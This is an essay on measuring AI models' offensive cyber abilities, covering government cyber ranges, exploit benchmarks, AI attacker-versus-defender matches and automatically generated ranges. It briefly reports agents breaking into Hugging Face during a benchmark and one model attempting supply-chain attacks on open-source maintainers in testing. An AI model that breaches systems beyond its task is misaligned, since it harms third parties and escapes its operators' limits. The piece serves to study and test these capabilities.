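Zero Energy's results went from no successful attempts to success on every attempt, with no model in between. Step scoring let AISI measure partial progress on The Last Ones, but it requires a list of steps, which nobody can write without knowing the route.

Scoring against a guessed list of steps could mislead. If AISI had awarded a point for compromising an external machine, reasonably assuming that an attacker would have to start there, the Astra models could have missed that point and still reached the goal.

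*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports the number of machines over which the attacker gains full control, a measure that needs no planned route. In the better of two sessions on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, an AI agent discovered 13 machines and took over 11 of them in just over four hours. The count shows how far an attack spreads but may be a poor measure of how close it is to its goal. In Zero Energy, a model could gain control of a dozen unimportant machines and be no nearer to the administrator's hash, or find a short route to it through very few machines.

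Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* uses attack trees, which set out what each step of an attack depends on. A tree can have several branches, so it can give credit for more than one route, but only for routes its author thought of. An automatic grader that reads the logs is more flexible because it could recognise a useful discovery that nobody had predicted. Without a known solution, though, it would have to guess how useful the discovery was.

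That last problem gets easier once a model has solved the range. AISI now has 23 successful runs of Zero Energy. It could identify the discoveries those runs had in common, turn them into milestones, and check how many GPT-5.6 Sol reached. The milestones would come too late for the first round of tests, but they could measure weaker models more finely from then on.

Time and cost can still rank models that always succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a little over a third of GPT-6 Astra's median time and about 40% of its cost. But individual runs vary a lot. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget. That time is roughly a third of the model's own median. The difference is about as large as the one between the two models, so testers need many runs before they rely on such a ranking. Cost also depends on the developer's prices, so a price cut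 would look like an improvement in capability.

### Five months of work, solved on first use

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive. AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts of cyber progress during the year, but progress still exceeded them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian report on AISI's announcement.

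Part of the problem is that models keep improving while a range is being built. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. If AISI used Zero Energy soon after finishing it, work began around June, and the range was still incomplete when GPT-6 Astra came out in September. Zero Energy may have been obsolete as a test of the best models before it was ready.

AISI's time-horizon trend gives a rough idea of how long the attack in a new range must be. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it slightly more than doubles during a five-month build. For the range to last another year after that, the attack would have to be about 12 times as long as anything the best models could manage when work began, or 19 times as long if the doubling time were four months. These figures indicate only the scale of the problem, because they treat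 length as the only source of difficulty, which Cooling Tower shows to be wrong.

Building a range in one month instead of five would reduce the factor of 12 to about 7. But Ghanem explained that ranges take so long because a realistic one needs firewalls, several operating systems and working defensive tools. It also needs clues that make sense together, such as a document on one machine that reveals something about another part of the network. Software that assembles ranges automatically from a stock of weaknesses tends to lose this coherence. And the people with the right skills are mostly busy defending real networks, which Ghanem thought was probably a good thing.

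Buying a range is quicker. SpecterOps advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios, as well as custom ones. But a scenario sold to many customers has more chances to leak into a model's training data, so a tester who wants a test to stay secret for a long time may still have to commission one.

Builders could also try the newest models on a range before finishing it. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price would cost about $2,000, far less than five months of expert work. An early trial could reveal that current models easily get past a particular defence, and the builders could then strengthen it. The trial wouldn't show how the finished network would perform.

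A solved range also keeps some value. AISI plans to run other companies' models on Zero Energy, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Like the fixed suite, the range also remains useful for testing open-weight models, which Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks will probably match Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027. Zero Energy is well suited to showing when that happens, because GPT-5.6 Sol always failed it and the Astra models always solved it. The range took five months to build and had no useful life at the frontier, but it will perhaps be useful for several months for tracking how quickly this level of capability spreads.

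### A floor, and a warning against over-reading it

AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". Better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the models' performance. The models also worked offline, because AISI had tightened its controls on internet access after the July incident. A real attacker, by contrast, could look things up and download tools. Since the Astra models solved every completed run, any improvement would be in speed, cost and success against harder networks.

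Besides the router error, other conditions made the attack easier. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, as is common in such tests. It had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates login secrets from the rest of the system, because it worked badly on virtual machines that run inside other virtual machines. Its absence could matter a good deal, since the goal of the test was to steal a login secret. The systems also had no security updates from September 2026 onwards.

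The network's size and neatness could have made it either easier or harder to attack than a real one. It had no cloud services, real users or leftovers from older systems. Cloud services might have added defences that the models didn't face here, while old systems and careless users usually give an attacker more openings.

AISI's floor on what the models can do therefore applies only to this network as it stood. The models could succeed less often against a company that carried out the same security plan without the gaps.

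The NCSC's Haigh called the result a significant step up but said it was not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today", Infosecurity Magazine reported. He said it was also not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

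These statements are consistent, because many companies are less secure than Zero Energy. Haigh based his estimate on the security practices that the NCSC commonly finds, and the range alone could not have supported it. He advised removing unnecessary exposure to the internet, fixing vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and replacing or disconnecting old internet-facing systems that nobody can patch or monitor. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new, but said it had become more urgent.

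According to Diario TI, Haigh also said that organisations could detect such attacks, but warned that detection would help only if they reacted in time. Zero Energy could not test this, because its security software ran automatically and no person or AI system was there to investigate an alert and shut the attacker out. AISI had argued in April that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the strongest models, and said it would work on ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* likewise recommends that cyber evaluations include active defenders. Zero Energy's results suggest that stronger passive defences are a poor substitute for active defenders, at least for keeping a range difficult.

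Mathur reported that the next version of Zero Energy will have stronger network isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. AISI wants to learn separately how models gain access and what they can do once they have it. The two positions would also give crude partial credit that doesn't depend on a planned route, since a model that succeeds from inside but fails from outside would get an intermediate result. No model got an intermediate result in the first round.

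## Tests built from real software vulnerabilities

Zero Energy took five months to build, partly because AISI had to invent a believable company. Testers who use real software can skip that work. When developers fix a flaw in an open-source program, the public record contains the old code, the new code and usually a note on what was wrong. A tester can restore the old version, ask a model to attack it, and use the fixed version to check the result.

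### From bug report to task

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs random inputs and saves any that cause a crash. OSS-Fuzz retries each saved input as developers change the code, so when the crash stops, the service detects it within about a day. The researchers searched that day's changes for the one that fixed the flaw, which gave them the code from just before and just after the fix. GPT-4.1 then condensed the developers' note on that change into a short description of the flaw.

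The model gets the description and the old code, often hundreds of thousands of lines, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. A program runs the input on the old version and the repaired one. The model passes if only the old version crashes. If both crash, the model has probably hit a different flaw.

In the 2025 results, Claude Sonnet 4 passed 17.9% of the tasks, and GPT-5 passed 22.0% of a random subset of 300 when set to reason at length. Scores now seem close to the benchmark's practical limit. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* urges the industry to move to broader tests. The company found that some apparent failures came from flaws in the test, such as a description that didn't match the repair, and it doubts that the difference between scores of 90% and 95% means much.

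Errors like these are hard to avoid when software builds most of the tasks. Wang and colleagues checked 300 CyberGym tasks by hand and found that their filter for informative descriptions was right 96% of the time. If that holds for the whole suite, about 60 tasks have poor descriptions. Those tasks hardly matter when the best model fails four tasks in five, but a model that scores 95% fails only about 75 tasks, and most of those could be faulty.

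### From a crash to control

A crash shows that a flaw exists, but an attacker has to turn the flaw into control of the program. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model gets towards that control. It restores 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers, and leaves V8's normal defences on. One defence is a sandbox, which confines the damage from a V8 flaw to a limited area of memory. For each flaw, the model gets a description and the code change that fixed it, and has 300 turns to build an exploit.

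Lee and Brumley divide exploitation into 16 capabilities, grouped in five tiers. Their results show on how many of the 41 flaws each model reached a tier in at least one of three attempts:

| Tier | What the model managed to do | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Run the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | Trigger the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 5 |
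| 3 | Gain some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 0 |
| 2 | Get past the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Run code of its choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On a pass-or-fail test, every model except Mythos Preview would have scored zero, including five that the table leaves out.

A program does all the grading. For example, to test whether an exploit can read memory outside the sandbox, the program puts a random number there and checks whether the exploit returns it. It repeats the test with new numbers and memory layouts, so an exploit that relies on a fixed answer fails.

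These tiers allow partial credit without a known attack route, which AISI could not give on Zero Energy. They describe what the attacker can do to the program, whatever technique the attacker used. This works because attacks on a browser engine tend to pass through the same stages, while attacks on a company network vary much more.

The ranking still depends on the scaffold. Without prompts during the attempt, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached tier 3 on 16 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 13. When Lee and Brumley added such prompts, including a reminder to submit partial work, Gemini fell to 8 and GPT-5.5 rose to 22.

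*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of software but gives no partial credit. It contains 898 flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to run unauthorized code, which it proves by retrieving a hidden flag. An AI judge then reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the model exploited the assigned flaw. OpenAI's agents were attempting ExploitGym when they broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026.

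This last rule widens Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 from 8% to 31%. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210, but only 157 and 120 of those counted. In the rest, the model had usually found a more useful flaw near the assigned one, and sometimes it had given up on the assigned flaw and looked elsewhere. The rule makes sense for judging how dangerous a particular flaw is, but the total flag count is a better measure of what an attacker could do with the model, because an attacker can use any flaw that works.

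The judges seem reliable. In a check of 58 attempts, one agreed with human experts on all of them, and the other, based on Claude, agreed on 56. In both errors, the Claude judge accepted an exploit of the wrong flaw. It was the only judge of Mythos Preview's attempts, and at the same error rate, about five of that model's 157 successes would be wrong, too few to affect the ranking.

OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, about three and a half months after the test's publication on 15 May. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, had welcomed ExploitBench and ExploitGym as new tests that were not yet saturated. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's launch figures, relayed by the security vendor Penligent. On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%, compared with 17.5% for Mythos Preview in May,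 though OpenAI may have used different limits on time or attempts.

ExploitGym therefore seems to have room left, but nobody knows how much. Wang and colleagues don't have a working exploit for every task, and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. If a model stalls at 60%, it might have reached the limit of its ability, or the remaining tasks might be impossible. ExploitBench still separates weaker models. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a November paper on getting the most out of agents in long exploitation tasks, reports how often they reach ExploitBench's top two tiers.

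### Newer flaws and harder flaws

Developers disclose new flaws all the time, which provides material for new tests. Software can also do much of the work of turning these flaws into tests. In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) built an automated pipeline, assisted by AI agents, that has turned disclosed flaws into 920 tasks. In each task, the model must find a flaw, prove that it exists and repair it.

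Newly disclosed flaws help prevent contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the answers in its training data. A flaw disclosed after a model's training data ends cannot have leaked this way. Public benchmarks are especially prone to contamination. Lee and Brumley released their code and the transcripts of the publicly available models, so outsiders can check the results, but later models could memorise the released material.

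After OpenAI began to doubt Astra's perfect score, it built a private version of ExploitBench from 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 11.5% on this version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post.

The two scores may measure different things, so the fall from 100% to 39% is weaker evidence of memorisation than it seems. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* says that the ExploitBench score combines five attempts at each flaw, while OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of code execution. If 39% is the success rate of a single attempt, and attempts are independent, a model would succeed at least once in five tries 92% of the time. Attempts at the same flaw are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a change in scoring could still explain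 a large part of the drop.

The new flaws may also have been harder. Testing a model trained before either set came out would show whether they were, because both sets would be new to it and any difference in its scores would reflect difficulty instead of memory. But the original ExploitBench flaws date from 2024 onwards, and models trained before then are almost certainly too weak to exploit any of them.

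CyberGym is a better test because even the weaker models of 2025 could solve some of its tasks. Wang and colleagues compared each model's success on flaws disclosed before and after its training cutoff. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 11.9% of the older tasks and 12.5% of the newer ones. GPT-4.1 solved 9.7% and 5.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Memorisation and rising difficulty would both have lowered the scores on newer flaws, so the lack of a clear drop is some evidence against both, but it isn't strong because GPT-4.1 solved only eight of its 142 newer tasks. The result also comes from an easier task than exploitation, and from weaker models that may have memorised less.

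A benchmark from Anthropic shows more directly that a test can be new to models without being hard for them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Real attackers had exploited all 12, but this was reported only after the models' training data ended, so the answers could not have leaked. Mythos Preview still saturated the test, exploiting every contract in simulation when given eight tries at each.

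A steady supply of new flaws solves the problem of contamination but not of difficulty. Testers can build harder tasks from the same flaws by requiring a more difficult result, switching on standard defences, or withholding information. Most of ExploitGym's tasks on ordinary programs reuse flaws from CyberGym but require the model to take control of the program instead of crashing it. When Wang and colleagues reran the successful ExploitGym tasks with defences enabled, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. GPT-4.1 passed about 9% of CyberGym's tasks with a description of the flaw and 3.5% without one.

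Using recent flaws also has drawbacks. CyberGym includes only flaws that software developers had patched at least three months earlier, to avoid helping attackers. Only 139 usable flaws came from about the last nine months of its collection period, or about 16 a month. A fresh batch is therefore either small or slow to gather, and it goes stale once AI developers train new models on later data. A small batch also gives imprecise results. If a model's success depends mainly on which flaw it gets, a score of 39% on 20 flaws has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Because each new batch contains different flaws, testers also have to rerun older models on it to see whether newer ones have improved.

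### Money, counts and cost

Testers could instead score models on the value of what they find or steal. BountyBench contains 40 web application flaws for which companies paid bounties, or rewards for reporting them. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) describes how BountyBench attaches those dollar values to separate tasks of detecting, exploiting and patching the flaws. This gives more weight to flaws that the companies cared about.

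But a bounty is a poor measure of difficulty. Google offers the same $10,000 for every flaw in ExploitBench, to the first person who submits a working exploit. Yet one class of flaws, in the part of V8 that runs WebAssembly code, was much easier for most models to exploit than the rest.

Anthropic's smart-contract benchmark scores models by how much money they steal in simulation, converted at the exchange rate on the day of the real attack. Mythos Preview stole $35 million, and the next best model stole about $20 million. Much of the difference came from contracts that other models failed to exploit, so a few large balances can decide the result, even though the difficulty of exploiting a contract doesn't rise in proportion to the money it holds.

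The score has a ceiling too, because a fixed set of contracts holds a fixed amount of money. Cheng and colleagues report that revenue has doubled every 0.7 months since Claude Opus 4.5. At that rate, $35 million would grow to about $5 trillion in a year, far more than 12 contracts could hold. Mythos Preview has exploited all 12, so its successors can improve only by taking more money from each. To keep measuring improvement, testers would need to add new contracts, and the trend would then depend partly on how much money those contracts held.

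Counting previously unknown flaws avoids the problems of fixed supply and contamination, since nobody knew the answers. But it takes a lot of checking, because crashes can far outnumber new flaws. Agents attempting CyberGym produced 759 inputs that crashed software versions in which developers had fixed the assigned flaw. Only 35 of those inputs still crashed the latest versions, and Wang and colleagues traced them to nine unknown flaws.

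Counts of new flaws are most useful when models search the same programs under the same conditions. CyberGym tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 431 projects. GPT-4.1 found 7 previously unknown flaws and GPT-5 found 22, with 4 in common. GPT-5 had also done better on the benchmark's known flaws, so the two measures agree. But a count doesn't show how severe the flaws are.

Cost per success can even mislead testers about which model is better. Kassianik and colleagues ran models on Cybench's puzzles with safeguards on. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solve, at $0.42, because it refused 91% of the time and refusals cost almost nothing. It solved only 9.4% of the puzzles, while GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% at $1.16 per solve.

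The average also doesn't show how much each additional solve would cost. When Kassianik and colleagues raised the spending cap on DeepSeek V4 Flash from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt, its average cost per solve rose from $1.03 to $1.45, but the additional solves cost about $4.60 each.

Failed attempts can make up most of the cost. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5's successful attempts cost $23 on average, but its cost per success was about $259 with failed attempts included. An attacker who doesn't know in advance which flaws the model can exploit would face the higher cost.

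### An outside benchmark in a government assessment

On 23 July 2026, AISI and CAISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a chart comparing Kimi K3 with other models on ExploitBench, a benchmark Lee and Brumley had released only ten weeks earlier.

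By using it, the two governments got a difficult exploit test without having to build one, and outsiders could examine the tasks and the grading. They also had a baseline, because Lee and Brumley had tested an earlier model, Kimi K2.6. That model triggered 16 of the 41 flaws but gained no control inside the sandbox on any of them.

The benchmark's limits also apply to the institutes' results. It covers one browser engine, so a high score is weak evidence that a model could attack a company network. Its tasks include only 41 flaws, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points either way. Since the tasks are public, nobody outside Moonshot can be sure that Kimi K3 was not trained on them.

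### Running costs and smaller subsets

Building tasks from existing flaws is cheap compared with building a range, but running them may be expensive. Lee and Brumley report that Mythos Preview cost an average of $204 per attempt, or about $25,000 for three attempts at each of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. The same attempts by MiniMax M2.7, the cheapest model they tested, cost about $95. One attempt by GPT-5.5 at each ExploitGym task cost about $31,000 in total.

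Running CyberGym cost about $3,000 per model in 2025 with extended reasoning turned off. The random subset of 300 tasks is a cheaper option that cuts the workload by 80%. A model that would pass 50% of the full suite would usually score within five percentage points of that on a random 300 tasks, and a model that would pass 90% would usually score within three. The subset can therefore show that a model has improved from 20% to 40%, but it can't reliably separate two models at 90% and 92%.

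Testers could reduce the error by choosing tasks instead of drawing them at random. Tasks that every current model passes, or that every one fails, don't help rank those models, so dropping them saves money with little loss of accuracy. But the tasks that every model fails would reveal a jump in the next generation. A trimmed subset is therefore good enough for routine checks on updates to a known model, but testers should still run the full suite on a new flagship.

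## AI attackers against AI defenders, and tests written by AI

Cyber evaluations could get harder as models improve if AI systems defended the targets or wrote the tasks. The essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* recommended both ideas in June 2026, and AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges.

### Matches between agents

In an attack-and-defence capture-the-flag (CTF) contest, two teams receive identical vulnerable machines, and each tries to break into the other's while repairing its own. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 such matches, each lasting 15 minutes, on the commercial hacking platform Hack The Box. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running on Claude Sonnet 4. A team could earn up to 300 points for capturing flags and up to 200 for keeping its own services running, so a defender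 that secured its machine by shutting it down would lose points.

Twelve of the 23 matches ended in draws. Most often, neither team captured a flag or lost any uptime, which reveals little about either team. Captured flags decided only three of the other 11 matches. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) put different models against each other in 20-minute matches, and ties were again the most common result. This is probably partly because the matches were short, since attacks on AISI's ranges can take many hours.

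Whether attack or defence succeeded more often depended on the definition of a successful defence. Of the 46 teams, 54% patched at least one flaw, while 28% broke into the opposing machine. However, 24% patched a flaw and kept their services fully available, and 15% did both and also kept the attacker out. Balassone and colleagues found no significant difference between attack and defence under either stricter definition, although with only 46 teams, they could easily have missed a real gap of ten percentage points.

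*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* adds AI defenders to larger networks. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every test. Without a defender, it captured all 6 flags on a six-machine network and 20 of 30 on a 30-machine network. A defender guarding a single machine made little difference on the larger network, where the attacker still captured 18 to 21 flags. When a central agent controlled every machine, or each machine had its own agent, the attacker captured no flags on either network within the 60-minute limit. With Opus 4.6 as the central agent, the defence cost less than $3 per session.

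These defences succeeded on the larger network by setting the firewalls to block everything, which left every server unreachable. A real company could not work that way, and the defences would have lost uptime points in Balassone and colleagues' matches. An attacker's score of zero is also as uninformative as a perfect one, because a much stronger attacker would do no better against a disconnected network.

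The researchers also used two more realistic ranges. On the company network described earlier, the attacker took over 11 machines in about four hours with no defender. With Opus 4.6 defending, it took over six machines in 12 hours, but it still gained control of the company's accounts. The defender had changed the passwords but left the default login on the monitoring system, whose logs recorded the new passwords. A range with no defender can't show whether an attacker would find and use such a mistake.

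The other range simulated a healthcare provider and a government agency. Without a defender, the attacker took over 16 machines in about 48 hours over five sessions. With a defender, it took over none, but the researchers ended that session after seven hours of little progress. Comparing the two totals therefore exaggerates the defender's effect. In the first undefended session, which lasted about four hours, the attacker took over only three machines. The defender also had a 30-minute head start, a map of the network and its administrator passwords.

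The researchers argue that these ranges will stay difficult because attackers and defenders benefit from the same advances in AI. Their experiments don't test this, since the attacker never changed, and some of their results count against it. They also tried alias2-mini, a small model from Alias Robotics, where most of them work. It captured no flags as an attacker on the smaller ranges, but as a defender it stopped as many as Opus 4.6 did. A stronger model can't improve on a firewall that blocks everything. On the company network, where defending took more judgement, alias2-mini locked itself out and the attacker again took control of 11 machines.

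Attackers and defenders may also improve at different rates as they get more computation. Kassianik and colleagues found that doubling DeepSeek V4 Flash's spending cap raised its score on investigating recorded attacks only from 73.0% to 73.9%. On hacking puzzles, a somewhat larger increase in the cap had raised its success rate from 76% to 86%. If live defence behaves like these investigations, giving both sides more computation would make a defended range easier to attack.

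A few researchers have begun to let both sides adapt. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), coding agents write programs that attack or defend simulated robots, and each new generation can study the opponent's previous program. *CyberPersistBench* (2026), which tests whether an attacker can keep its access to a machine, uses preconfigured defences and leaves adaptive defenders to future work. AI defenders can therefore make a range harder, but these experiments don't show that a company network would stay hard through several generations of models.

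### Elo ratings

Because a win rate depends on the strength of the opponents, chess players use Elo ratings, which predict the result of a match from the gap between two ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. If A leads by 200 points, the exponent is −0.5, and 10^(−0.5) is about 0.32, so A should win 1/1.32, or 76%, of the matches. With a 400-point lead, A should win 91%. Testers run many matches, usually count a draw as half a win, and choose the ratings that best fit the results. *The Token Games* (2026), in which models write reasoning puzzles for one another, also estimates separate ratings for writing puzzles and solving them. Cyber testers could likewise rate attack and defence separately, since a model like alias2-mini may be much better at one than the other.

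If each new model wins 76% of its matches against its predecessor, each generation adds 200 rating points, and the fifth successor is 1,000 points ahead of the original model. Its predicted win rate against the original is 99.7%, so a tester who used only that opponent would see almost no further progress. The rating can keep rising because it also uses matches against newer opponents and the formula has no maximum.

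Rating models by matches works only if the pool contains opponents of similar strength. A model that wins every match has no finite rating, for the same reason that a model that passes every task has no finite time horizon. Better attackers will also gain nothing if the defender can close every route into the network. Frequent draws narrow the gaps between ratings. A team that drew half its matches against an opponent and won the rest would lead by only about 190 points.

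Precise ratings also require many matches. If a model wins 76 out of 100, its true rating lead could plausibly be from 130 to 290 points. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 100 attacks would cost about $17,000, not including the cost of the defender. Testers can compare distant generations by keeping old defenders in the pool, but the errors accumulate. If each link between generations is uncertain by 80 points either way, a comparison across four links is uncertain by about 160.

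A rating also measures only relative strength, so it doesn't show whether a model could breach a real organisation. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) rates 39 models at chess, with the weakest fixed at zero. Gemini 4 Carbon has 1,648 points and GPT-6 Astra 1,437, so Gemini should take about 77% of the points in games between them. Adding 1,000 to every rating would leave that prediction unchanged. Similarly, an attacker rated 200 points above a defender should win 76% of the time whether both are novices or both are experts.

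Testers could make the ratings easier to interpret by adding a human security team or a network of known quality to the pool as an outside reference point. Anthropic enters Claude in cyber competitions partly to compare it with people, and one example it gives is a student contest in which teams defend networks against live attackers. Even with a human benchmark, the ratings would apply only to the kinds of network tested.

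Even within one pool, ratings can mislead. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the ratings of unchanged game-playing agents could shift significantly when the set of other agents changed. For *VGC-Bench* (2025), researchers trained a new opponent to exploit each of their highest-rated Pokémon agents, and the new opponents won nearly every game. A top-rated cyber defender could have a similar weakness that no attacker in the pool had found, and real attackers would have good reason to look for it.

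These ratings all come from games and puzzles. Balassone and colleagues could not have used their matches to rank models, because every team used the same model, and *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* has too few sessions for useful ratings. An open-ended Elo scale for cyber agents is plausible, but it still needs a large set of matches.

### Generating ranges

Software can create new tasks by rewriting an existing puzzle so that it looks different but works the same. This helps against memorisation but adds no difficulty. Software can also plant a known flaw in another program, or chain several flaws together so that an attacker has to exploit each one to reach the next.

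Language models make many mistakes when they write whole networks without constraints. *AgentCyTE* (2025) reports that their configurations often have incomplete layouts or omit essential parts such as routing. *ScenarioForge* (2026) therefore treats the model's output as a proposal, not as evidence that a service works or an objective is achievable.

In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a generator that builds ranges from known flaws and then attacks them to check that they work. They began with 257 vulnerable services from public collections. An AI agent attacked each one, and a separate program checked whether the agent had reached a hidden objective. Another agent then tested what a successful attacker could do next, such as reading files, running commands or reaching an internal network. This worked for 239 services, and the generator stored the attack procedure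 for each.

The generator then placed flaws in networks with three layers, one vulnerable machine per layer. It combined flaws only if each attack gave the attacker what the next one required. An exploit that only lets the attacker read files, for instance, can't lead to one that requires running commands. The generator screened 23,789 proposals and kept 1,840. Finally, an agent with the stored procedures tried to carry out each complete attack, and a program checked the hidden objectives in order. The agent succeeded on 1,148 ranges, or 62%.

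Jiang and colleagues compared four ways of combining the flaws, with 200 proposals for each:

| How the generator combined flaws | Network ran properly | Agent completed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 88.5% | 4.0% |
| By matching descriptions | 91.0% | 13.5% |
| By matching what each attack gives and requires | 94.0% | 43.5% |
| By also checking known technical requirements | 95.0% | 60.0% |

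A tester who checked only that the machines were running would have accepted most of the random combinations, but the agent could complete the attack on very few of them. Running the attack is a much stronger check because it shows that at least one solution works. However, it doesn't rule out an easier route that the builders missed, as happened with the router in Zero Energy.

Each vulnerable machine holds a hidden objective, so a program can record how far a model gets without relying on the model's own account. Jiang and colleagues audited 150 accepted ranges. The original flaw behaved as it should in 146 of them, and the generator correctly recorded what each attack required and what it gave the attacker in 142. These error rates of about 3% and 5%, like CyberGym's faulty tasks, would matter most once models passed nearly everything.

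To find out whether a change makes a task harder, testers can vary one feature and hold the rest constant. Each of the 287 attack chains comes in four network sizes, from about 7 visible machines to about 50. On the larger networks, the success rate of Kimi K3, the best model tested, fell from 61% to 50%, and the model used 70% more tool calls. Withholding information had a larger effect. Kimi K3 solved 56% of the ranges when it knew the network layout, the flaws and any login details it needed, but only 15% when it knew just the entry address and the objective.

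The generator is also quick. Setting up each candidate and attacking it for the first time took 16 minutes on average, or about 500 machine-hours for all 1,840. A generator could in principle fix shortages of long tasks, such as the one in AISI's time-horizon suite. But the 1,148 ranges contain only 287 different chains, so they provide less evidence than 1,148 independent tasks would. If each chain counts as one task, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

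### Can a model write a test that it can't pass?

RangeFactory partly shows that a model can write tasks beyond its own ability. DeepSeek V4-Pro did all the construction work but solved only 36% of the ranges when it had to attack them without the stored procedures, while Kimi K3 solved 56%. DeepSeek V4-Pro could build ranges that it usually failed because it had worked out the attacks one flaw at a time, with exploit materials to help, and had kept the answers.

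Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A program can confirm in moments that a model has recovered a hidden string, even if finding the string took days. Planting a flaw can also be easier than finding one, since the builder knows where the flaw is and the attacker has to search for it.

The validation step still limits how hard the tasks can be, because the generator discards any range that its own agent can't solve when given the answers. When Kimi K3 tried 150 of the rejected ranges, it solved 12. At that rate, about 55 of the 692 rejected ranges were solvable, and they were probably harder than average. Using a stronger model for validation would recover some of them.

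Combining simple steps can produce tasks harder than any one step. After breaking into the first machine, Kimi K3 succeeded about 87% of the time at each of the next two. If that rate held, it would finish a ten-machine chain about 21% of the time. But the extra length mainly tests reliability, as it does on The Last Ones. The chain might never require the original research that AISI saw on Zero Energy.

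RangeFactory's chains are much shorter than that. All the tested chains have three steps, run in a straight line and use publicly known flaws, and nobody defends the network. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) warns more broadly that generated ranges may be structurally correct but limited in substance. Ghanem's worry that automatically assembled ranges lose coherence also applies here.

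Jiang and colleagues have shown that a generator can cheaply produce many solvable ranges that separate mid-strength models, but not that it can challenge the strongest ones. They tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, but not Sol or Mythos Preview. Each model had only one attempt of up to an hour per range. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy without a planted route, so three known flaws in a row would be unlikely to give it much trouble.

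## Choosing what to test from records of real attacks

A generator like RangeFactory can produce a thousand solvable ranges, but it can't show whether real attackers need help with the tasks in them. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, published by Google DeepMind in March 2025, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues used records of real attacks to identify the stages that take attackers the most resources, then tested an AI model on the skills those stages require. They argue that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is that it could greatly reduce the resources needed for those stages.

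### From 12,000 records to 50 tasks

The researchers began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Many of the examples they list are mundane, such as looking up published flaws or making a fraudulent business email more persuasive. They combined these records with detailed break-in reconstructions from Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, and with a public database of major incidents.

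They used this material to choose seven typical attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. These were phishing, malware, denial of service, intercepting communications, zero-day exploits, and two attacks on websites (SQL injection and cross-site scripting). They then divided attacks into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the final theft or damage.

The records show where attackers try to use AI, but not how many resources each stage of an attack takes. To estimate that, ten security experts at Google studied 13 major attacks from 2010 to 2023, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. They judged how many days of work and how much money each stage would take a typical Google security expert without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days to dollars using a salary of $500,000, and defined a bottleneck as any stage that needs at least 10% of an attack's total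 resources.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
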